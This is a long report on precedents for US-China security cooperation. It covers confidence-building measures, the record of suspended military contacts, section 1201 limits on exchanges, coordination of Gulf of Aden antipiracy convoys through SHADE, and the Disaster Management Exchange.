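# Precedents for US-China cooperation on security rules

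## What counts as security cooperation, and the limits on it

Security cooperation between rival states means any arrangement in which their governments or armed forces work together, share information or accept limits on their own conduct to make both safer. Security cooperation between the United States and China began as a partnership against the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, Washington agreed to sell China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), artillery-locating radars, anti-submarine torpedoes and better electronics for their fighter aircraft. This cooperation ended in 1989. Since the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when the PLA held missile exercises off the island's coasts and the United States sent two aircraft carriers, planners on each side have had to consider a war with the other. Cooperation since then has been narrower, consisting of patrols against pirates, rules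 for ships that meet at sea, telephone lines and promises about hacking.

### Four kinds of cooperation

The simplest kind of cooperation is work on a common task. From December 2008, the Chinese and American navies both fought piracy in the Gulf of Aden, each for its own reasons. They mostly needed deconfliction from each other, which means sharing enough about their movements to keep their forces from colliding or getting in each other's way.

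Rules of conduct cover how forces behave when they meet without a shared task. The two governments issued such rules for encounters between ships in November 2014 and added an annex for aircraft in 2015.

Communication links carry information through telephone lines, scheduled meetings and advance notice of large exercises. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, is only a communication link. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2015) described it as an agreement "to talk about talking".

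A pledge of restraint is a country's promise not to do something it could do. At a summit in June 1998, the US and Chinese presidents announced that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. In its strategy report that year, the Pentagon called the step "symbolic" but said it had reassured both sides.

One document can mix several of these, but the distinction matters because some are easier to check than others. A warship on patrol is visible to anyone, and a captain who has to swerve knows at once who broke the rule, but nobody outside the other side's command system can see where a missile is aimed.

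Most of the commitments in these arrangements are voluntary. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. They usually lack enforcement, and they make a rival's conduct easier to interpret and accidents less likely to escalate. Governments tend to record them in a memorandum of understanding (MOU), an arrangement between governments or militaries that is normally neither a treaty nor legally binding. A norm is looser still, a shared expectation about how states should behave that need not be signed or legally binding. A hotline is a standing communication link for use in a crisis. Verification is how one side checks that the other is keeping its commitments.

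The US and Chinese militaries do little to verify each other's compliance. For the encounter rules, the closest thing to verification is a joint annual review, most recently held at an MMCA meeting in Shanghai in November 2026, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The two delegations discuss the year's incidents, which falls far short of inspection.

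Part of the reason is that the two sides disagree about openness. Nancy Gallagher, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, observed in *Rethinking U.S.-China Security Cooperation* (2014) that American officials had more confidence in intrusive inspections and sanctions, while their Chinese counterparts were ambivalent about transparency and preferred to handle doubts about compliance quietly. Chen Zhou, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, said in 2011 that Western militaries see transparency as the basis for trust, while the PLA wants trust before it will be transparent. Kurt Campbell, who had run Asia policy at both the Pentagon and the State Department, argued in 2014 that China deters by keeping others uncertain, while the United States deters by displaying its power. If he was right, when the United States asks China for openness, it is also asking China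 to give up some deterrence.

### A record of breaks and resumptions

Military contact between the two countries stops and starts. These are the main breaks since the Cold War partnership ended.

| Break | Who cut contact, and why | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1989 | Washington, after the Tiananmen crackdown | Autumn 1993 |
| May 1999 | Beijing, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Late November 1999 |
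| April 2001 | Washington, after a Chinese fighter and a US surveillance aircraft collided | Defence talks resumed in late 2002 |
| October 2008 | Beijing, over a US arms sale to Taiwan | 2009 |
| January 2010 | Beijing, over a further arms sale to Taiwan | Autumn 2010 |
| August 2022 | Beijing, after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | From November 2023 |

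The entries leave out some complications. In 2001 the Pentagon drafted a full suspension of contacts, the White House objected, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld settled for approving them case by case. The November 2023 agreement reopened a hotline, but it was little used afterward, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* (2026).

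Only the 2001 break in military contacts grew out of an incident between the two forces. Arms sales, a congressional visit, a massacre and a bombing in Yugoslavia caused the others, so the people running the contacts could not have prevented those breaks, however well they did their work.

Roy Kamphausen and Jessica Drun of the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, wrote a chapter on military ties in Tanner and Wang's *U.S.-China Relations in Strategic Domains* (2016). They concluded that both sides now more or less accepted a standard of not cancelling military contacts, since Beijing had responded to the latest US arms sale to Taiwan by threatening sanctions on the manufacturers, without cancelling any contacts. Beijing cancelled military contacts again in 2022.

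US-China relations are currently improving. In May 2026 the Pentagon chief travelled to Beijing with the US president. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026) reported that this was the first such trip since the two countries normalized ties in the 1970s. Given the history above, the current improvement is weak evidence about how relations will stand in 2028.

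### Section 1201

American law also limits what the two militaries may do together, even when relations are good. The limit arose from a disagreement over what happens when you show a rival your strength.

Between 1997 and 2000 the Pentagon followed a policy that Kamphausen and Drun call "deter by engagement". It hosted six of the seven members of China's Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, on the theory that commanders who had seen American power up close would avoid fighting it. Many in Congress thought the visitors were gaining useful military knowledge. In October 1999 Congress restricted military contacts with China through section 1201 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000, the annual law that sets defence policy. *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, traced the restriction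 to the discovery that China had obtained American nuclear weapons technology through espionage. It also complained that Chinese officers had been given broad access to US warships, exercises and even manuals.

As it now stands in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the section bars the Secretary of Defense from authorizing any exchange with the PLA that would "create a national security risk due to an inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve things. Seven concern how American forces operate: projecting force abroad, nuclear missions, advanced combat involving several arms or services, advanced logistics, surveillance, military activity in space, and experiments with new ways of fighting. Four concern what the Pentagon holds: chemical and biological defences and other capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction; arms and military technology that it might sell or transfer; secret or restricted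 information; and its laboratories. The remaining item is a catch-all, "other advanced capabilities".

One sentence then exempts "any search-and-rescue or humanitarian operation or exercise".

The scope of the ban depends on the word "inappropriate", which Congress did not define. The section contains no separate waiver, although Zhou Bo, a fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described one that lets the Secretary lift the ban in *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military* (2015). Instead, the Secretary judges whether a given exposure is inappropriate, which has much the same effect in practice but leaves the Secretary personally answerable to Congress for the decision.

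The section therefore steers cooperation towards safe subjects. Planners turn first to rescue and relief, because anything else needs somebody senior to decide that the risk is acceptable and perhaps to defend the decision at a hearing. When the US Navy invited Chinese ships to RIMPAC, its large Pacific exercise, in 2014, it offered surface gunnery, counter-piracy, disaster relief and medicine, search and rescue, and diving and salvage. The Chinese navy asked for training in boarding a resisting ship from a helicopter, and the Americans refused.

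It is hard to know how much of this the law caused. In 2010 Admiral Robert Willard, who led US forces in the Pacific, testified that no exchange then under way came close to what the law prohibited. The law may already have discouraged proposals that would have tested it, or American officers may have been just as careful without it. In 2014 General Martin Dempsey, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that Congress might relax the restrictions, so at least one senior officer found them constraining.

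Zhou complains that each side uses the law as an excuse. The Pentagon cites it to refuse what it does not want to show, then plays it down when it wants to ask about Chinese nuclear, space and cyber forces. PLA officers can refuse those requests by reminding the Americans that such topics are "inappropriate" under American law. Zhou also argues that the law has failed, because the PLA grew strong anyway. The PLA did grow stronger, but that does not show what it would have learned from freer access.

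The 1999 list names space but does not mention artificial intelligence. On any ordinary reading, though, "other advanced capabilities" would cover a demonstration of a military AI system. The ban applies to exposure, so it would not cover discussions about rules for such systems.

### The case for engagement and the case against

People who favour practical cooperation say that it builds habits that survive rivalry. Kamphausen and Drun interpret the record of breaks in this way, because contact resumed after each crisis up to 2010 even though neither government had changed its basic policy. They also noted that Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, went ahead with a visit to Beijing in November 2015, days after a US destroyer had sailed through disputed waters in the South China Sea. They thought the visit would have been "postponed" in earlier years.

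The habit argument has a weakness, though, because habits formed in one region do not always carry over to another. In February 2011 the commander of the US Seventh Fleet remarked that Chinese warships ignored ship-to-ship calls in Asia even though they made such contact in the Gulf of Aden.

Shared interests explain cooperation better than habit does. *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* (2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws lessons from case studies of cooperation between rivals, which CSIS and the Brookings Institution, both Washington think tanks, commissioned. Washington and Moscow both joined the campaign against smallpox during the Cold War. The Soviet Union kept importing cases from India and Pakistan, and the United States was spending heavily on a vaccine that sometimes had severe side effects. Each wanted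 the result, so neither had to trust the other. On this account, an arrangement lasts as long as both sides still want what it delivers, which resolves the Gulf of Aden puzzle. China wanted the pirates gone, but it also wanted American ships to stay away from its coast, and answering their radio calls did not help with that.

The opposing view is that engagement with Beijing has failed or been exploited. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, write that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed". Their main examples are Westinghouse and North Korea. In 2006 China signed an agreement that put Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor at the centre of its nuclear power programme. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the American company's technical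 and design data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. China also voted for UN sanctions on North Korea and has insisted since 2006 that it observes them, yet in 2022 the G7, the EU and three other countries were still asking it to stop helping sanctioned petroleum products reach the North. They expect Beijing to act the same way in AI safety talks, trading the appearance of cooperation for looser controls on American technology and then breaking what it signed.

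These examples are evidence about different things. Westinghouse handed over a valuable design as part of the deal, and a hotline transfers nothing comparable. The sanctions case is closer to a security rule because it concerns a promise that others found difficult to enforce. The more telling evidence on military contacts is about reciprocity. A former US Army attaché in Beijing told Congress in 2000 that when Defense Secretary William Cohen asked to see Chinese air defences in 1998, the PLA showed him "a hollow shell of a local headquarters", although Chinese leaders had seen America's national command centre.

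The critics' best argument is about leverage, and it draws on the same table of breaks that encourages optimists. If Washington wants the contacts more than Beijing does, Beijing can suspend them to show displeasure and then get something for resuming them. CSIS reports a broader worry that American eagerness for Chinese help lets Beijing press Washington to back off elsewhere. Few of these critics want to end all contact. Most of those the Congressional Research Service surveyed would keep senior-level and strategic talks and drop the exchanges that touch on how forces fight.

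So the argument cannot be settled in general, because a relief exercise, a reactor contract and a promise not to hack expose the parties to different risks. It is more useful to ask the same four questions about each arrangement: what each side gained, what it had to reveal, how compliance could be observed, and what happened when relations worsened.

The two sides need not gain equally or want the same things. One navy may want safer flights while the other wants recognition as a peer. *Public Law 106-65* (1999), the original act, required a yearly report on the benefits that the Chinese and the Defense Department each expected from military contacts. Congress has since removed that requirement from section 1201. The twelve forbidden areas reflect a concern about revealing too much, which the PLA shares. As the weaker force for most of this period, it had more reason for secrecy. Compliance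 may be visible to the other party immediately, to intelligence agencies only much later, or to nobody.

When relations sour, an arrangement may continue or lapse, or one side may withhold cooperation under it to punish the other. It may also stay formally in force while calls go unanswered.

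## Antipiracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden

The Gulf of Aden lies between Yemen and Somalia, and ships sailing between Asia and Europe through the Suez Canal have to cross it. By 2008 Somali gangs in small, fast boats were capturing merchant ships there and holding the crews for ransom. The average ransom eventually rose from about $150,000 to more than $7 million. Dozens of navies sent warships. Most served in one of three multinational forces, run by the United States, NATO and the European Union. China, India, Japan, Russia and a few others kept their ships under national command. The American and Chinese navies therefore patrolled the same waters against pirates without a common commander.

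Fighting piracy suited Beijing as its navy's first regular mission far from home. Erickson and Strange (2013) point out in *Chinese Antipiracy Operations in the Gulf of Aden* that pirates want money and have no political cause, so a government that professes to stay out of other countries' affairs could fight them without taking sides. China's trade also passed through more pirate-infested water than any other country's.

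### Permission to act, and the first Chinese ships

Any navy may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, but foreign warships ordinarily have no right to make arrests in a country's territorial waters, which extend twelve nautical miles from the coast. Somali pirates could therefore escape by fleeing into Somalia's waters. The UN Security Council addressed this in 2008, when it passed four resolutions on Somali piracy, all with China's support. Resolution 1846 let states act inside the territorial waters, and Resolution 1851 let them pursue pirates on land. Chinese officials continued to stress that Somalia was still a sovereign country and that foreign forces needed its government's consent.

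China did much less than the resolutions allowed. Its warships drove pirates off but did not hunt them, and by 2013 it had not held any pirates on its own soil. Erickson and Strange give some reasons for this caution. Pirates throw their weapons overboard, so evidence is hard to collect. China had no special courts for trying foreign pirates and did not want to try them in its ordinary courts. The Chinese scholar Huang Li also warned that killing pirates might lead the gangs to single out Chinese ships.

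China's first task force left on 26 December 2008 under Rear Admiral Du Jingchen, with the destroyers *Wuhan* and *Haikou* and the supply ship *Weishanhu*. Although Beijing's October freeze on military contacts with Washington was still in force, the commander of a task force in the US-led coalition wrote to Du that he would try to coordinate with the Chinese at every opportunity.

From then on China usually kept two warships and a supply ship in the gulf and replaced them every three or four months. By December 2012 its task forces had protected more than 5,000 merchant ships, about half of them foreign. Japan's own escorts had protected 2,805 by that September.

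### Sharing the water without sharing a command

Coalition warships mostly patrolled zones and guarded the ships passing through, while China and the other independent navies mostly escorted merchant ships in convoys. Both methods work better if merchant ships keep to a known route. In 2008 a task force of the US-led coalition, the Combined Maritime Forces (CMF), outlined a patrol area in the gulf. The following year a shipping centre belonging to the EU force set up the Internationally Recommended Transit Corridor, a marked lane running the length of the gulf. It separated merchant traffic from Somali and Yemeni fishing boats, which are hard to tell from pirate skiffs.

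China could hardly have joined the coalition's antipiracy task force, even if it had been willing to serve under an American-led command. Members had to install CENTRIXS, an encrypted American communications system. The United States gave it only to navies it trusted, and Erickson and Strange thought China and Russia were unlikely to allow such US equipment on their warships.

In December 2008 the three multinational forces started Shared Awareness and Deconfliction, or SHADE, a conference in Bahrain for everyone fighting piracy in the area. SHADE cannot give orders, and each navy decides what to take part in. The United States paid for it. Officers from China, Russia and India were attending by July 2009, according to MarineLink's *Bahrain Meeting on Counterpiracy* (2009). The conference met every three months by 2012 and had met 27 times by March 2013, so the early meetings must have been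 more frequent.

Dave Bancroft, a Royal Navy officer who had begun his career chasing Russian submarines, described sitting between a Russian admiral and a Chinese general on an American base. Zhou Bo, the PLA critic of section 1201, was the Chinese delegate at all 27 SHADE meetings, a period that spanned the 2010 break in US-China military contacts. It probably helped that other countries also took part in SHADE, so attending conceded nothing to Washington.

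The practical results were modest. China moved its convoy route five miles north to avoid overlapping with the coalition's coverage. Chinese warships that had finished an escort sometimes stayed on to fill gaps in the other forces' patrols, and China shared some imagery from maritime patrols.

Beijing wanted a larger role. In October 2009, after the pirates had begun attacking much further out in the Indian Ocean, it proposed dividing the waters around the Horn of Africa into zones and making one country responsible for each. In November it held a conference to promote the idea, and it was also lobbying to chair SHADE. Zones would have let China do more without exchanging intelligence codes with NATO, which the retired Rear Admiral Yin Zhuo called a sensitive matter. But some zones would have been much busier than others, and a government with a weak navy would not have wanted to admit that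 it could not protect its own zone. China stopped pressing the plan at SHADE.

China's bid for the chair failed because SHADE's terms of reference of January 2010 let a country or coalition chair only if it kept ships permanently available for patrol boxes in the corridor. China's ships were busy with their own convoys. The rule was reasonable, since whoever leads the meeting ought to have a stake in the common patrols, but the three Western-led forces had written it, and it kept the chair among them. One SHADE participant told Erickson and Strange that China was trying to "validate its own contributions, but not to change the status quo".

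### How a merchant ship got through

A shipowner could choose between a convoy and a group transit. In a group transit, ships of similar speed enter the corridor at a set time and cross together without an escort, relying on nearby patrols. The EU-linked Maritime Security Centre – Indian Ocean (MSCIO) still publishes details of group transits and of the convoys that independent navies run. The EU force currently runs no convoys in the corridor.

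Shipowners applied to join Chinese convoys through the China Shipowners' Association. At first only ships from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan could apply, but the transport ministry later opened the service to foreign ships. It was free for everyone. The ministry considered what each ship could do and sent recommendations to naval headquarters, which settled the plan. The ministry then told each ship when to be at the meeting point. The association posted detailed schedules before the 15th of each month. Ships slower than ten knots could ask for special arrangements with at least a week's notice.

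Scheduling the convoys was complicated. Ju Chengzhi of the transport ministry explained that they had to fit the Suez Canal's fixed opening times, and that a merchant ship arriving before the warships could not safely wait in dangerous water. Many ships failed to follow the procedures in the first month, and after the Spring Festival of 2009 the organizers began planning sailings around the amount of traffic in each part of the gulf.

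At the meeting point, the escorts lined up the merchant ships in columns and took positions beside or between them. The early convoys had about four ships, but one in March 2010 had thirty-one, in three columns. Armed Chinese marines boarded the lead ship, the ships on the outside, and any ship with a deck close to the water, because pirates climb aboard from skiffs. Helicopters often flew ahead to look for suspicious boats.

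The escorts spoke to merchant ships in English on VHF channel 16, the universal hailing frequency. Warships of different navies also talked by radio and used a chat room on Mercury, an internet-based system that the EU force had introduced in 2009. The Chinese took to it quickly. It was safer than the commercial email that navies had been using, and it did not require American hardware. In 2012, however, the Chinese navy escorted the *Shiuh-fu 1*, a Taiwanese fishing boat that pirates had released, and it emerged that somebody had also asked the EU force to help the boat. Members of SHADE wanted all such requests to go over Mercury, so that two navies would not set off to help the same ship.

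Chinese escorts escalated gradually when pirates approached. On 18 March 2010 the Chinese ship *Zhenhua 9* was slow and reached the meeting point late, so the supply ship *Weishanhu* stayed behind to escort it alone. Pirate boats closed in, and *Weishanhu* moved between them and the *Zhenhua 9*. When the boats were a mile and a half away, its crew fired two red flares. At one mile they fired explosive charges and flash bombs, but the boats kept coming. Thirty-four minutes after the first flares, *Weishanhu*'s commander ordered machine-gun fire into the water ahead of the boats, and they scattered.

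Calls for help from outside the convoy were harder to handle because the escort had to leave the ships it was guarding. In June 2011 pirates threatened the merchant ship *Hyderabad*, 25 nautical miles from a Chinese convoy. The frigate *Wenzhou* sent helicopters to disperse the pirates and then went to fetch the ship, leaving smaller craft to guard the convoy until the frigate returned.

Shipowners could tell whether a navy was doing what it had promised, so inspectors were unnecessary. If a warship had missed a published sailing, a group of merchant ships would have waited at sea for it, and their owners would have complained the same day.

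### The shared convoy timetable

Until 2012, the independent navies' convoys tended to bunch together. Rear Admiral Monty Khanna of the Indian navy explained that Chinese, Indian and Japanese convoys used to set out within a few hours of each other, leaving long parts of the day with no convoy. China and Japan agreed to coordinate their escorts in March 2009, but a common timetable took almost three more years.

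According to the EU naval force, EUNAVFOR, the Chinese, Indian and Japanese navies coordinated their convoy schedules through SHADE, in a working group that meets the day before each SHADE conference. For each cycle, one "reference" navy sets its sailing dates first, and the others fit theirs into the gaps. The trial, from January to March 2012, covered 29 convoys, ten of them Chinese, ten Indian and nine Japanese. China was the reference navy for the first cycle and India for the second. South Korea joined later in the year. The finished timetable went onto the website of the EU shipping centre, where any shipowner could read it.

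Under the timetable, each navy kept its own ships, rules and methods and shared only the convoy dates it was already giving to shipowners. This made every convoy more useful. Erickson and Strange saw the cooperation between India and China as a relationship of convenience and did not expect it to ease the two navies' rivalry elsewhere.

The arrangement survived a serious quarrel between China and Japan. In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the East China Sea islands that China also claims, and relations between the two countries deteriorated badly. The programme that the working group brought to SHADE in March 2013 still gave China, India and South Korea their turns, and it assigned Japan to submit the finished schedule in June.

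### Drills with the US Navy

Direct contact between the Chinese and American ships was more fragile. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese task force commander visited the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain in December 2010, and American officers went aboard the Chinese landing ship *Kunlunshan* in return. The two navies then planned a joint exercise for 2011. According to Erickson and Strange's *Pragmatic Partners, the Unsung Story of U.S.-China Anti-Piracy Coordination*, China apparently cancelled it because of wider strategic frictions.

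The destroyer USS *Winston S. Churchill* and the Chinese frigate *Yi Yang* held the first exercise on 17 September 2012. According to U.S. Central Command's *US and China team up for Counter-Piracy exercise* (2012), the *Churchill* played a captured merchant ship, and a mixed American and Chinese team boarded and searched it and helped sailors acting as its crew. The exercise lasted about six hours, including a discussion and lunch.

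The second exercise, on 24 and 25 August 2013, was more ambitious. Miles (2013), in *U.S., Chinese Navies Exercise Counterpiracy in Gulf of Aden*, reported that USS *Mason* and the Chinese destroyer *Harbin* practised a night boarding, with *Weishanhu* as the captured ship. They also rehearsed hostage situations and medical emergencies, and fired their guns at an inflatable target. Each navy landed a helicopter on the other's ship for the first time, according to Simoes (2013) in *US Navy seeks more cooperation with China in counter-piracy exercise*.

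The third joint exercise began on 11 December 2014 with USS *Sterett*, the Chinese frigate *Yuncheng* and the supply ship *Chaohu*. *US, China Conduct Anti-Piracy Exercise* (Alston and Coffer, 2014) reports about 700 participants, boarding drills and communication practice. The two navies also tried out a code for unplanned encounters at sea that they and other Pacific navies had adopted that April, according to the Chinese report *China, US navies implement code of conduct* (2014).

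The official American accounts of these exercises mention no shared command, encrypted link between the ships or exchange of intelligence. Captain Joseph Naman, who commanded an American destroyer squadron in the region, said in 2013 that he hoped the drills would encourage China to join the coalition. China did not join, and the drills gradually ended. *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (Campbell 2021), an overview for Congress, found that the only bilateral exercise since 2017 had been an annual one on disaster relief.

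The patrols continued. Campbell described them as coordinated since 2008, and recorded at least one occasion on which American and Chinese warships coordinated their response to an attempt to seize a Chinese cargo ship off Oman. In September 2012, the Chinese warship *Yi Yang* postponed a supply stop and spent twenty hours helping the American container ship *President Polk*, which had engine trouble. This record fits Erickson and Strange's argument at the time that quiet coordination through SHADE was worth more than the joint exercises, which got the publicity but depended too heavily on the state of US-China relations.

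### What stopped the pirates

Somali piracy collapsed during these years. Between June and September 2012, about 5,500 merchant ships crossed the gulf. Pirates attacked three of them and captured none, according to Rear Admiral Anho Chung of South Korea, who was coordinating patrols there. *China's Global Maritime Presence* (Erickson and Strange, May 2015) reported that Somali pirates had not carried out a successful attack since 2012.

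It is difficult to say how much of this the warships achieved, because shipowners were protecting their ships better at the same time. They put up netting, fitted secure cabins where the crew could shelter, and hired armed guards. Naman credited both the navies and the shipping industry when he spoke to Miles in 2013.

The locations of the attacks give limited evidence of why piracy declined. By October 2009 the pirates were attacking far to the south and east of the gulf, as one would expect if the patrols were making the gulf itself too dangerous for them. But the three multinational forces together had only about nine ships at sea on average, too few to guard the western Indian Ocean, so merchant ships there mostly had to protect themselves. The navies therefore probably deserve most of the credit inside the corridor, and guards and netting a larger share outside it. Neither explains the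 whole decline. In May 2012 EU helicopters also attacked a pirate base on a Somali beach, and by then some twenty countries were holding about a thousand suspected or convicted pirates.

Chinese media reported in 2010 that every ship under Chinese escort had been safe. This is weaker evidence of the escorts' effectiveness than it seems, because pirates who saw a convoy could wait for a ship travelling alone. The convoys were also safe partly because a few armed men were aboard the merchant ships, and private guards provide the same protection.

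### What China took home

The patrols made the Chinese navy better, as critics of cooperation with the PLA rightly point out. Erickson and Strange (2015), in *Six Years at Sea… and Counting*, concluded that China had trained thousands of sailors in distant operations and that many of the lessons would apply closer to home, where China has disputes with its neighbours and the United States. Some officers were promoted quickly after they returned. China also sent submarines, which are of little use against pirates in small boats. In its April 2013 defence white paper, China acknowledged that exercises with foreign militaries speed up the PLA's modernization, as the Congressional Research Service noted.

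Some of what the Chinese navy learned was very basic. An American helicopter pilot told the two scholars that he had seen Chinese ships stop and tie up together to transfer supplies, which US ships usually do while moving at 13 knots. A navy that has to stop to refuel would be very exposed in a war. Proceedings (2013), the US Naval Institute's magazine, presented the story as a sign that the Chinese were learning gradually. Chinese researchers also studied homesickness, gum disease and how to keep leafy vegetables fresh for forty days.

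Chinese task forces called at Djibouti for supplies at least eleven times between January 2010 and December 2012, and the antipiracy mission set off a debate in China about more permanent access to foreign ports. In 2017 China opened its first overseas military base, in Djibouti.

Coordination remained limited. The EU force tried and failed to persuade the Chinese to adopt compatible methods for refuelling at sea. China did not take part in the wider patrols across the Indian Ocean. Erickson and Strange got the impression from one article in a Chinese naval magazine that its writer would rather use other navies' resources than help build them up.

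The Chinese navy gained nearly all of this experience by being in the gulf, and Beijing did not need American permission to be there. If the coalition had shut China out of SHADE, the Chinese ships would still have come, and coalition officers would have known less about where they were going. Cooperation did expose the Chinese to NATO procedures and code words, through Mercury, and to American boarding drills, through the three exercises, but they learned much less from this than from years of continuous deployment. The other navies were also watching. The pilot who saw the clumsy refuelling was learning about a rival, and Rear Admiral Yang Yi, a Chinese officer, complained that some secret reconnaissance was going on.

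Other countries also benefited from the patrols. By 2013 about 70 percent of the ships that China was escorting were foreign. Erickson and Strange (2015), in *Chinese Cooperation to Protect Sea-Lane Security*, call the patrols a successful example of cooperation between China and the rest of the world. In 2013 they thought that China's navy would need enormous improvements before it could fight a major battle far from home. The navy has grown a great deal since then, so their assessment is less reassuring now.

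The arrangement probably lasted partly because it was so limited. A convoy timetable gave neither government much to withdraw in protest. Coordination that depended on a shared encrypted network would have needed continued political trust, and the next arms sale to Taiwan could have ended it.

### The Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz

In late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea, just beyond the western end of the corridor. The United States formed a coalition to protect shipping. China did not join, although it was still sending escort task forces to the Gulf of Aden.

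The conditions that had made it easy for Beijing to act against pirates did not apply to the Houthis. The Houthis presented their attacks as part of the war over Gaza rather than seeking ransom, so fighting them meant taking a side. Joining would also have put Chinese ships in an American-led coalition, which Beijing had avoided even when fighting pirates.

SHADE still took up the new problem. MSCIO describes SHADE's purpose as covering other maritime threats as well as piracy, in an area that includes the southern Red Sea. Christian Bueger, a scholar of maritime security, reports in *News from the Western Indian Ocean maritime security. A visit to SHADE* that a recent conference he attended centred on Houthi attacks and a revival of Somali piracy. *Coordinating and Deconflicting Naval Operations in the Western Indian Ocean*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists eight multinational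 naval operations in the region, along with independent navies, most notably China's. It finds that the structures from 2008 are still the main means of coordination among them but need updating.

Much of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, which has had far less traffic since the US war with Iran began. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments said that no country should charge a toll on international waterways. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) explained this as a reference to the strait. China buys a lot of oil from the Gulf, so a toll would cost it money, much as piracy did. But no promise of ships to enforce the principle was reported. Enforcement could mean confronting Iran, with which China has close ties, and Beijing has given no sign that it would do so.

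## Disaster relief and joint exercises

Section 1201 exempts disaster relief, so it was the easiest subject for the two armies to take up. They met regularly to practise it, and for a few years the Chinese navy practised it too, in a large American-led exercise off Hawaii. American commanders also hoped that officers who had planned a rescue together would find it easier to deal with each other on harder subjects.

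### The Disaster Management Exchange

U.S. Army Pacific, headquartered in Hawaii, and the PLA began the Disaster Management Exchange in 2005 and took turns hosting it. It started as a meeting of senior officers, according to Civil Beat's *American Troops Train Remotely With Chinese Army From Schofield*. The first field exercise took place in November 2013, when Chinese troops and Hawaii National Guardsmen trained together at Bellows, a military site on Oahu. The training then grew larger and more complicated each year.

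By then the exchange had three phases. DVIDS, the US military's media service, described the 2019 exchange in Hawaii. It began with two days of expert discussion among about fifteen people from each country, where Harry Kim, the mayor of Hawaii County, talked about the volcanic eruptions he had dealt with. A three-day tabletop exercise followed, in which officers talk through their decisions in a disaster without moving any troops. About 35 American military personnel took part. In the field phase, soldiers practised the work itself, which over the years meant searching mock rubble and trying out rescue techniques, often with civilian agencies.

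The 2019 scenario was a volcanic eruption in an invented country, whose government led a multinational coordination centre. In such a centre, the host's officials sit with officers from each country that has sent help and match requests to whoever can meet them. Most years had a similar scenario. The 2017 exercise in Portland, Oregon, involved a flood, and the stricken country asked both armies for help, Elder (2017) reported. The 2018 exercise in Nanjing involved an earthquake, according to DVIDS. Army News Service's *US, China conduct Disaster Management Exchange* (2013) also described a "fictional third country". At Guangzhou in January 2015, the two armies also ran the field phase through a coordination centre, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reported.

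The planners probably kept using an imaginary third country because it avoided awkward questions. Neither army had to picture the other's troops on its own soil or, since the host was in charge, take the other's orders. The setting was also realistic, since American and Chinese relief forces were most likely to meet in a poor country near both of them.

At the 2016 expert discussions in Kunming, speakers covered high-altitude rescue, the 2014 earthquakes in the surrounding province of Yunnan, and the military response to Cyclone Winston in Fiji, according to the U.S. Army's *U.S.-China DME participants hold Expert Academic Exchange*.

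The two sides had different reasons for taking part. According to U.S. Army Pacific's *US and Chinese Armies Conduct Virtual Collaboration on HA/DR* (2020), the American aim was to fit both armies into the region's international structures for disaster response. China's aims were more diplomatic if, as Ha (2023) says in *Melodie Ha Testimony*, Beijing uses exercises on relief and other non-combat skills to manage its relations with particular countries.

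Neither side had to reveal much in the exchange. Relief operations use skills that armies need in war, especially moving people and supplies quickly to places with broken roads and no power. But the talks covered matters that are not secret, such as how Honolulu passes a request for help up to the state government. Neither side made a promise it could break, so the most a government could do to undermine the exchange was not attend.

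For a long time, neither country suspended the Disaster Management Exchange between their armies, which Civil Beat called the only uninterrupted engagement between the two militaries. In 2018 Washington withdrew China's invitation to the RIMPAC naval exercise, and Beijing limited military contacts after an American arms sale to Taiwan and US sanctions on the PLA department that buys its weapons. The two armies still held the exchange in Nanjing that November.

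The sixteenth exchange, held online from 10 to 12 November 2020 with no tabletop or field phase, appears to have been the last. *U.S.-China DME participants hold virtual Expert Academic Exchange* (Schuster, 2020) describes briefings on running a coordination centre, early-warning systems and military help to civilian authorities. The armies met online that year because of the pandemic, but that does not explain why they have not resumed the exchange since. When Beijing cancelled several military meetings in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, its published list did not include the disaster exchange, which suggests that the exchange had already lapsed.

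There is no sign yet of a revival. A November 2026 Global Times report on resumed military contacts mentioned the maritime safety talks and a working group on crisis communication, but not the disaster exchange. The exchange is also missing from the summit outcomes listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Reviving it would be legal and cost little, so its absence probably means that neither government cares much about it.

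### Relief work in real disasters

American and Chinese forces have responded to several of the same disasters, but they have rarely worked together, in the sense of sharing a task or at least a plan.

The Sichuan earthquake of May 2008 killed nearly 70,000 people. Six days later, two US Air Force C-17 transport aircraft landed at Chengdu with tents, lanterns and ready-made meals. China showed goodwill by letting American military aircraft bring in relief, but the Americans' role ended at the airfield. The PLA, which had more than 100,000 troops in the province, distributed the aid.

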